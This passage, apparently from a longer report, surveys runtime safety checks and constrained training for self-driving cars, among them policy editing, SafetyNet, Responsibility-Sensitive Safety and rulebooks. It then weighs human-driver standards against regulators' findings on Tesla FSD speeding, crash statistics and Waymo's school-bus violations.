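Constraints can also be applied during imitation training. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate one ordinary imitation step with several safety steps, which move the network's actions towards the nearest action that satisfies the constraints. In a simulated racing task, this cut the share of runs with a violation from 15% to 1% and matched the lap time of plain imitation. Adding a weighted penalty to the imitation loss instead led to about six times as many violations as the alternating method, even at the best weight. The method takes more computation in training but needs no safety check while the car is driving. Its theoretical guarantee covers the situations in the training data, but a car soon leaves those situations once it makes errors.

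### Editing a finished policy

Further training can also damage driving that was fine before. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the trained policy as it is and add a network that corrects it only in certain situations. They define two sets:

- The *feasible set* contains the situations from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely.
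- The *recoverable set* contains the situations outside the feasible set from which some correction would bring the car safely back into it.

The edited policy is

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

where π is the frozen original, δ is the correction, and g is a gate that is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 elsewhere. When the gate is closed, the car drives exactly as before.

Nobody can list these sets for real traffic, so networks estimate them:

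1. The original policy drives in simulation. If a run ends in a collision or off the road, every situation leading up to the failure gets the label 0. Situations in runs without a failure get the label 1. A network F learns to predict the labels.
2. The correction network practises in situations where F is low. It earns a reward for getting the car back to where F is high, and the reward is worth more the sooner that happens.
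3. Another network, G, learns to predict how well this will go.
4. When the car drives, the gate opens if F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1. It closes when F rises above 0.9.

Guan and Li tested the result on 1,708 nuPlan scenes and compared it with conventional reinforcement learning that changed the whole network.

| Policy | Made safe, of 244 unsafe scenes | Still safe, of 1,464 safe scenes | Safe in total |
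|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 | 1,464 |
| Edited | 117 | 1,451 | 1,568 |
| Reinforcement learning on the whole network | 111 | 871 | 982 |

The two methods repaired about the same number of scenes, but ordinary reinforcement learning broke nearly 600 others, an example of policy drift. The comparison is harsh on reinforcement learning because it used only scenes in which the original policy drove unsafely, so its training data contained little of the ordinary driving it needed to preserve. A developer would normally include some ordinary driving.

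Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure leaves out 13 scenes that became unsafe. With those included, the total fell from 244 to 140, or by 43%.

They also prove that the edited policy avoids collisions as long as every disturbance leaves the car in one of the two sets. The proof assumes that the sets are known exactly and that the next situation follows predictably from the present one. The working system has only the networks' estimates of the sets, which come from simulated runs of limited length. It could therefore leave 127 scenes unrepaired despite the guarantee, although some of those may have been impossible to repair from the start.

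A scene counts as unsafe if the car collides with something or leaves the road. In one repaired scene, the car was slowing for a red light under the original policy when a vehicle pulled into its path from the side, and the two collided. The correction came on three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and sped the car up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second, so that it passed in front of the other vehicle with about half a metre to spare. Speeding up may have been the best way to avoid the collision, but under this definition the scene would have counted as repaired even if the car had run the red light.

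### A rule-based fallback

An older approach than Guan and Li's learned gate is to check each path against hand-written rules. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at the self-driving team Level 5 ran such a system on the streets of San Francisco.

1. A policy trained by imitation on 300 hours of driving plans a path.
2. The fallback layer checks whether the car can physically follow the path. It also checks whether the path runs a stop sign or red light, takes another driver's right of way or leaves the road, and whether it comes too close to where other road users are likely to be.
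3. If the path passes, the car follows it unchanged.
4. If the path fails, the layer generates alternatives along the lane, such as holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these and picks the one closest to the rejected path.

Copied driving therefore still influences the car after a rejection, since the replacement is the permitted path most like the original one.

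| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Policy alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of collisions, and it did nearly as well with policies trained on less than 50 hours of driving, so the quality of the imitation hardly mattered for avoiding collisions once the rules were in place. The most common reasons for rejecting a plan included that the car would leave the drivable surface, because the policy cut corners, or hit a large vehicle, because the policy treated all vehicles as roughly the same size.

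One collision every 217 miles is still a terrible record, even though passing within 5 centimetres of anything counted as a collision. In one failure, the policy had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. No rule limited how close the car could drive to the line, so the layer had allowed each move towards it.

The system drove more than 150 miles on public roads with safety drivers supervising, and the fallback layer was in control 7.9% of the time. At the simulated collision rate, the system would average less than one collision in 150 miles, so the road test shows that the design works in real traffic but is too short to show much about its safety.

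### Correcting a plan as little as possible

SafetyNet chooses from a short list of alternatives, while other designs calculate the smallest correction that makes an action acceptable. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a *safety layer* that estimates how each action would change the cost. Among the actions that keep the cost within its limit, the layer then picks the one closest to the policy's own.

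A *control barrier function* gives engineers another way to define which actions are acceptable. It is a function h of the car's situation that is positive where the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The car may do anything that keeps h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead, h is the distance to it minus 5 metres, and α is 0.5 per second. At 25 metres from the lorry, h is 20, so the car may approach at up to 10 metres per second. The limit falls to 5 metres per second at a distance of 15 metres, and to zero at 5 metres. If the policy outputs a speed of 8 metres per second at 25 metres, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it would reduce an output of 12 to 10.

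A usable barrier function also has to account for braking distance, because a real car can't change speed instantly. For moving traffic, it needs assumptions about what other drivers will do. Guan and Li object that barrier functions tend to be conservative, intervening early to keep the guarantee.

### A provable following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, spells out such assumptions about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. It is meant to put the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules:

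- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The rule about not hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

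d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if that is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car might accelerate before responding, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared.

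- During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- Braking from there takes 21²/8, or 55.1 metres.
- The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres.
- The gap must therefore be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres, which takes 2.0 seconds to cover.

Human drivers often leave less than the required 40.4 metres. A busy motorway lane can carry roughly 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. At 20 metres per second, their front bumpers are 36 metres apart on average, so if each car is 4.5 metres long, the average gap is about 31.5 metres. If every car kept a gap of 40.4 metres, the lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour. A policy that had copied drivers on such a road would break the rule most of the time, and a strict check would override it.

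The override can brake abruptly where many human drivers would just ease off the accelerator. Suppose a car pulls in 24 metres ahead, a gap of 1.2 seconds, and continues at the same speed. Under RSS, once the response time of the car behind is over, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. That takes about 0.7 seconds and slows it from 72 to about 62 kilometres per hour.

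But the required distance depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Required gap | In seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| Own car brakes at 6 instead of 4 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 instead of 8 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m | 2.8 |
| Front car could stop dead | 65.4 m | 3.3 |

If the car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared, a gap of 24 metres is safe and no intervention is needed. Whether the car drives like a human or keeps braking for people who pull in therefore depends largely on the assumed braking rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should set such values, because they determine what one driver may assume about another. They also suggest a shorter response time and harder braking for automated cars than for human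 drivers.

Under these assumptions, RSS comes with a proof that a car that responds as required will never hit the car in front from behind, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step, to check the proof for movement along the lane, and extended it to working code. The proof applies to an idealised car. On ice, a real car may be unable to brake at the assumed 4 metres per second squared, so the values have to change with the conditions.

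### When rules conflict

SafetyNet rejects any path that breaks a rule, but sometimes every available path breaks one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a way to compare such paths for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates a requirement. A *rulebook* ranks the rules by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that B breaks more badly than A.

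Suppose a stopped van partly blocks a lane with a solid line beside it. Censi and colleagues work through a case like this with four paths and four rules. In the table, 1 means the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer |
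| C: cross the line and pass with room | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer still |
| D: cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose the rule against staying blocked ranks highest and the rule on path length ranks lowest. Then C is best if keeping a distance from the van ranks above keeping within the line, and B is best if the order is reversed. If the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules, it allows either B or C, and the developer can choose.

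If the van fills the lane, B is impossible and the car takes C under both rankings. But if the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against staying blocked, the car takes A and waits until the van leaves. A rule against collisions would rank above all of these, so the car would also wait while anyone was coming the other way.

A rulebook therefore permits a justified breach, which deleting the recording or imposing a flat ban would prevent. Unlike a weighted reward, it also can't let enough progress make up for a collision. But even a tiny difference on a high-ranked rule outweighs everything below it. If the top rule were to minimise the risk of injury, the car would never set off, because driving always carries more risk than staying parked. The rules therefore need thresholds below which a violation counts as zero, and someone has to decide how much risk to allow. Rules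 of equal rank can also be combined with weights, which brings back the trade-offs of a weighted reward among those rules.

The ranking can be morally contentious. In one of nuTonomy's simulations, the car is driving at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, both coming slowly towards it. One is on the wrong side of the road, in the car's lane. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.9 metres to stop. Swerving into the other lane would give it more room to brake and a gentler impact, but the collision would be its fault. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranks above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there harder than it would have hit the other one.

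Censi and colleagues say that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules, but they estimated that fully covering the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

Rulebooks can also use data from human driving. For instance, the minimum distance from a parked vehicle can be based on how local people drive, while the hand-written safety rules ranked above it still apply.

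### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs the largest of these systems in public service, uses a separate validation layer, which it described in a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, it acts as "a hard backstop".

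Unlike SafetyNet's layer, this one is based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. That probably helps it handle situations too complicated for a short list of rules, but it also makes the layer harder for an outsider to understand. Neither post gives a figure for how often the layer rejects a path.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is from the planner. According to the 2025 post, the part of the model that generates paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", using the same processed camera, laser and radar data. If that processing misses a cyclist, the planner may choose a path that hits her, and the validation layer may fail to reject it. Any check has this weakness to the extent that it relies on the same perception as the planner.

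To guard against missed objects, the Mobileye paper proposes redundant sensing, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. Suppose each subsystem misses an object once in 10,000 cases. If the misses are independent, both subsystems miss it once in 100 million cases. But if a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as heavy spray, both miss it about once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often. Redundancy still helps a great deal, but the very small probabilities in safety arguments depend on the subsystems failing independently, which is hard to demonstrate.

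### After the override

A check that replaces a path can itself cause covariate shift. A human driver seldom makes an emergency stop halfway across a junction, so the policy has few examples of what to do next. It may also have learned that a stationary car usually stays stationary. Guan and Li criticise existing runtime checks because most of them address the immediate danger without accounting for whether the original policy can safely take over again.

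Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that disturbances and errors in the model of the vehicle would change the situations a policy encounters even if it imitated the expert perfectly. They propose a learned policy that plans the motion and a controller beneath it that counteracts disturbances, with a mathematical bound on how far the system can stray. Such a controller helps against a gust of wind or a worn tyre, but it is less clear how it would help after an override, which takes the car off the plan by design.

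Sudden braking also endangers the people behind. Suppose the car brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared, and a human driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed needs 1.5 seconds to react. She travels 30 metres before she starts braking, so she hits the car even if she then brakes equally hard. Under RSS, she would be responsible because she was following too closely, but that doesn't reduce the passengers' injuries.

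Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered giving the car in front a duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. They rejected it because that duty could contradict the duty to brake for a car ahead. Without the duty to speed up, the car can work out its response to every other vehicle separately and apply the strictest result, which keeps the calculation fast and the proof simple.

In SafetyNet's simulations, the fallback layer reduced uncomfortable braking by 92%. The learned policy evidently braked hard far more often than the rules did. The reduction would be smaller for a smoother policy. The simulated drivers also braked to avoid collisions, and they may have been more attentive than real drivers.

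### What a check can't ask for

A safety check removes unsafe paths, but it can't make the policy propose a considerate one. The policy has to learn from the demonstrations or the reward to leave a gap for a merging driver, or to slow early so that a pedestrian can see the car is going to stop. A strict check can even interfere with this behavior. When the car lets someone in, the gap becomes shorter than RSS allows, so the car has to brake.

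*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. Censi and colleagues make a similar observation about the "Massachusetts left", a local turning habit that surprises outsiders. A rulebook can include a local custom once someone has noticed it and found a way to measure it. A car that copies human drivers can learn the custom without anyone doing either, which is a good reason to have it learn such norms from demonstrations.

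Too much caution can be discourteous to other drivers. With SafetyNet, the car fell well behind the human driver's pace 29.5% more often. Vitelli and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions, though they expect that a refined layer could be less conservative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject some rules as too cautious. They argue that a car would block traffic if it could change lanes only when no other driver had to adjust at all.

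### With or without a separate layer

Waymo regards its separate layer as essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that systems that use a single network to get from sensor data to steering had not met the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, which they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its head start, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

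The best argument for a single network is that every added rule has drawbacks. A check can reject good paths, and engineers have to maintain it as roads and laws change. If the check is also active during training, and the reward scores only the car's final actions, the policy is not penalized for planning dangerous paths, because the check always catches them. Cao and Borrelli's results suggest that a network can be trained to satisfy some constraints without any check. But 1% of their simulated races still contained a violation, which would be far too many on a public road.

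Written checks work best where engineers can state the requirement exactly and the sensors can measure it reliably, as with staying on the road or stopping at a red light. SafetyNet's 95% reduction in collisions is good evidence for this, although the result came from simulation and the original policy was weak. A regulator can also read a written check and demand a change, as happened with Tesla's hand-written rolling stop in 2022. This is harder to do when the check is itself a learned network.

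A provable check also reduces how much a company must prove by counting crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or about 30 million miles. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and they argue that the count would have to restart after any change to the planning software. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which is enough for a meaningful comparison with people but less than 1% of those 30 billion miles.

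## What have deployed systems done, and which driver are they held to?

Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare them with human drivers, but the result depends on which human driver the car has to match. Average crash rates include crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A driving examiner expects better driving than that, and a police officer can fine even an excellent driver for breaking a rule when no harm results.

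### Four possible standards

Companies usually compare their cars with the average driver, because crash statistics cover everyone on the road. This standard is low because it includes impaired and distracted drivers. If impaired and distracted driving made up 5% of miles but caused 40% of crashes, the other 95% of miles would have 63% as many crashes per mile as the average. A car that crashed 20% less often than average would then be safer than traffic as a whole, but more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

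British law sets a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Courts already use nearly the same phrase when they decide whether a person drove carelessly. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance on what is preventable includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

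Waymo has used a stricter model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). In 2022 the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona and simulated 16 cases in which a driver had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Waymo's software avoided two more crashes than the NIEON driver, 12 (75%) compared with 10 (62.5%), even though the NIEON driver never looks away.

A newer model comes from Delft University of Technology and Waymo. According to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), it combines perceiving the situation, choosing between braking and steering, and carrying out the manoeuvre. The researchers gave it the same information as human drivers in three situations: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car entering the lane, and a car failing to give way. Its reaction times and choices resembled those of the humans. Waymo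 already uses the model to assess its own cars. This is a conflict of interest because Waymo helped to build the model, though the researchers have published the work in a scientific journal, where others can criticise it.

The last standard, the letter of traffic law, is the easiest to state, but it rules out justified breaches, such as crossing a solid line to get past a stopped van. For his doctorate at Delft, Lucas Suryana designed an extra layer of software that, according to IO+, also considers the reasons and expectations of the people around the car. The British Act does not require zero risk of a traffic infraction. It counts a car as driving legally if that risk is "acceptably low".

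### Five kilometres per hour over the limit

The four standards differ on whether a self-driving car may drive at 55 km/h on a clear road where the limit is 50 and all the other cars are doing 55.

| Standard | May the car do 55? |
|---|---|
| Average driver | Yes, because the average driver here does |
| Careful and competent driver | Doubtful. An examiner would probably object, but many people who consider themselves careful drive this way |
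| Always-attentive reference driver | No answer, because the model describes how a driver responds to danger and not how fast she should have been going |
| Letter of the law | No |

The extra speed matters in an emergency. If a child steps out 27.7 metres ahead, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared can just stop in time from 50 km/h. At 55 km/h, the same driver would hit the child at 28 km/h.

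But a computer that reacts in half a second can stop from 55 km/h in 24.3 metres. Judged by stopping distance, it is safer at 55 than the human is at 50, so a company could argue that its car meets the careful driver's standard while breaking the law. A critic could reply that the computer would need only 20.7 metres from 50, and that it is giving up some of its safety advantage to save the passengers a few seconds. Both calculations are right, but the company and the critic disagree about whether the car should be as safe as a good human driver or as safe as it reasonably can be.

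### Who is the driver of a Tesla?

For most of Tesla's cars, the law holds the person in the driver's seat to the standard, so that person is responsible if the car speeds. The company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch it. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system provisional approval for the Netherlands, which other European countries could choose to recognise. RDW says that a car with FSD "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

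This settles who pays the fine but not how the software should drive, and it doesn't work when nobody is in the driver's seat. On 9 October 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened a review of a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis, estimating that there are 1,000 of them. The petitioner alleges that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied three video links. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

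Supervised FSD has struggled with the same kind of limit. University of Queensland (2026) describes a 100-day trial in which drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. In one case the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, when it no longer applied. Errors in both directions suggest that the software had trouble working out when the limit applied, since a car that had only learned to drive fast from fast drivers wouldn't slow down near a school at night.

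### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's broadest inquiry into how FSD obeys traffic law is PE25012. NHTSA (2025) opened it on 7 October 2025 to cover about 2.88 million cars. The opening document counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Two kinds of violation are the most common:

- Cars drove into junctions against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports filed by the manufacturer. Four of those six crashes injured someone.
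- Cars entered or tried to enter lanes for oncoming traffic, sometimes during a turn and sometimes past wrong-way signs. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports.

In a letter to Tesla of 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) put the total at 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA says only that these 80 reports "may relate" to the alleged defect, and two reports can describe the same event, so the total does not establish 80 violations, although journalists often report it that way.

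The public record shows no upgrade of PE25012 to an engineering analysis, a stage that means NHTSA has found signs of a real problem. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports such an upgrade for a separate FSD investigation, which is about sun glare, fog and dust and began a year before PE25012.

Copied habits are unlikely to explain most cases of the cars running red lights, since few people do it on purpose. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This suggests a local cause, such as a signal that the cameras misread or an error in the map. In some other incidents, the car stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. American drivers are usually allowed to turn right on red after stopping, so the recordings contain many cars legally leaving a red light,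 and a network could have learned this too broadly. It could also have mistaken another lane's green light for its own. The published descriptions fit both explanations.

NHTSA is requiring Tesla to provide a timeline of each crash that shows what the system perceived, whether that conflicted with the map, and what it planned to do. The timeline could show whether perception failed, because the system recorded a red light as green, or planning failed, because it recorded a red light and planned to drive on. It wouldn't show whether that plan came from the demonstrations or the reward, because both shaped the same network. Finding that out would require examining the training data or training the network again without the suspected cause.

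Because a person is supposed to supervise FSD, NHTSA's investigation focuses on whether the car's sudden moves leave that person enough time to react. This is a narrower question than whether FSD drives like a good driver. Some reports describe the car swerving into the opposing lane with little notice, which even a careful and competent supervisor can't do much about.

### A setting for breaking the limit

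The cause of speeding is much clearer when the driver tells the car to speed. Tesla's European software had a *speed offset* function that let the driver raise the car's maximum speed by up to 50% above the detected limit, so a driver could set a maximum of 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In the United States, drivers instead choose between modes such as Sloth, Chill, Hurry and Mad Max, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026).

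The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, objected to FSD's speed offset function in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Its legal argument, set out in auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, rests on point 5.3.7.4.9 of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. Under that point, the system must not let the driver set a default offset that takes the maximum speed above the limit. ETSC adds that the European exemption under which RDW approved FSD did not cover this function.

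A second function, *contextual max speed*, adjusts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings, which according to ETSC can include the speed of other cars. ETSC accepts that road layout can help a car identify the limit, but it objects to treating other drivers' speed as evidence of what the law allows. It is less firm in claiming that this function breaks Regulation 171. The function builds the average driver's standard into the software, so even if an engineer removed every speeding driver from the demonstrations, it would still let the car copy speeding from the traffic around it.

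European governments disagree about whether to approve Tesla's system while it can exceed speed limits. TimesLIVE quotes a letter in which the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed that ability. The agency argued that automated systems that "systematically exceed legal speed limits" would undermine the law and the expected safety benefits. Denmark and Estonia approved the system on the grounds that the human driver is responsible for its speed.

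Tesla then partly conceded. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), RDW announced on 3 November 2026 that it had approved a lower maximum offset of 10%. The setting returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default. Tesla had agreed the 10% cap with the German government, which promised to support approval across the EU. The system is also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving.

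The ten per cent margin means Tesla's software is now allowed to drive at 55 where the limit is 50, as in the example above, if the driver asks for it. RDW's reason is that the margin may be necessary for traffic to flow safely and smoothly. ETSC reads the UN rule as allowing no margin. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says that EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population.

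### 44 in a 30 zone

Cars can also exceed the speed limit when nobody has asked them to. A Belgian organisation that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists tested FSD over three days in July 2026, driving one new Model 3 for about 400 kilometres. The results were published in September in johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026).

| Type of street | Places tested | Places where the car exceeded the limit | Average of the highest speeds there |
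|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in the Brussels region | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h |
| Residential zones with a 20 km/h limit | 12 | 5 (42%) | About 26 km/h |

Testers noted the car's highest speed in each place with a 30 km/h limit, and those peaks averaged 44 km/h over the 16 places where it broke the limit, according to auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*. Several reports misleadingly say that the car "averaged 44 km/h" in 30 zones, but its average speed over all 29 places would be lower. The peaks still matter, because a pedestrian may step out when the car is at its fastest. johanna.be cites the World Health Organization's estimate that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die if hit at 44 km/h as at 30.

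The testers had set the speed offset to zero and switched contextual max speed off, so neither function caused the speeding. Failure to read the signs doesn't explain many of the cases either, because according to auto.cz the screen often showed briefly that the car had read a 30 sign, then displayed 50 as the limit in force. The wrong limit appeared in about 90% of the 30 zones.

The most likely cause is therefore the step between reading a sign and deciding which limit applies. In Belgium, a sign at the entrance to a 30 zone applies until another sign ends it, so a driver can pass several junctions without seeing the number again. Software that required a new sign after each junction, or relied on an outdated map, would go back to 50. The peak speeds fit this explanation, since 44 is too fast for a 30 zone but within a limit of 50. Demonstrations from drivers who speed in such zones may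 also have contributed, but the speeds can be explained without them. Determining how much each factor mattered would require Tesla's logs.

The same car also did well at courtesy, which is harder to write down as a rule. The testers found it cautious and considerate towards pedestrians and cyclists, and it often let them go first. But in Belgian cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that it tried to pass the same cyclist four times in one drive, and the supervising driver stopped it each time. Overtaking a slow cyclist is normal and legal on most roads, so a car that had learned to drive courteously elsewhere could easily do this. To avoid it, the car needs to know the local rule. It also failed to show the correct speed limit in any of the six cycle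 streets.

Jalopnik also describes a test in which a Citroën C3 identified all seven speed limits and the Tesla identified one. Seven signs are too few to rank the two systems, but the test shows that a cheaper car's sign reader could identify the limits on those streets.

Tesla and its critics judge the cars by different standards. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that its cars do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic, which defends them by the average driver's standard. The Belgian testers measured the car against the posted limit. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry relied on the human supervisor, who "remains 100 per cent responsible". But a supervisor has less reason to notice that the car should be doing 30 if the screen shows a limit of 50.

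### Tesla's crash figures

According to auto.cz, Tesla also claims that cars with FSD active had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas, over more than 100 million kilometres in five European countries.

Two US senators had attacked the company's earlier American figures in a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). They made four main objections:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
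- It compared fairly new Teslas with all American cars, which are older on average and lack some safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel six seconds before impact moves the crash out of FSD's record.
- It relied on data that cars send automatically, and a badly damaged car may send nothing.

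The European comparison avoids the second objection because it compares Teslas with Teslas, but people may still switch FSD on mainly where driving is easy. The figures for a supervised car also reflect the person and the software together, so the system's crash record benefits when the person brakes for a red light that the software would have run.

NHTSA's crash reports can't replace Tesla's figures. The senators point out that the agency doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. For PE25012, NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, which would at least let the agency calculate one.

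### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's figures are better evidence, because nobody sits behind the wheel to correct the car. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the most detailed comparison with human drivers in 2025, in Traffic Injury Prevention. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took the human crash rates from records for the same areas, and adjusted them for unreported crashes and for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was to blame.

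The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but there were so few of these that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims, which take blame into account. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, where the insurer would have expected 26 from human drivers. Neither comparison is fully independent of Waymo, but they use different data and agree on the direction and rough size of the difference, so it would be hard to dismiss both.

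Both use the average driver as the standard, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They also apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo operates, which is why Popular Science says that recent research supports the company's safety claims "in certain cases". The public evidence on how Waymo compares with the stricter NIEON standard still comes mostly from simulation.

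### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its flashing red lights and extended stop sign signal that children are getting on or off. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, and Austin's school district reported about 20 similar cases. In December Waymo recalled the software in roughly 3,000 cars. By then the district had recorded more cases involving cars that had already been updated, so the first fix was evidently incomplete.

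The causes seem to differ. Waymo said that in Atlanta the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was pulling out of, and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign. That would be a failure of perception, or of caution about what might be hidden. In an Austin case from January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past, so the software was at most at fault for accepting the answer.

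Imitation could have played a part in other cases. Surveys of American school-bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year, so recordings of ordinary driving would contain examples, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its cars learned from any. Waymo says a separate validation layer checks the planner's paths against traffic law. That layer should have rejected the manoeuvre whatever the planner had learned. In the cases without a remote worker, it either didn't recognise the bus's signals or didn't apply the rule correctly.

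### Few crashes, many violations

Waymo's low crash rate and its repeated violations look contradictory, but they are compatible for several reasons.

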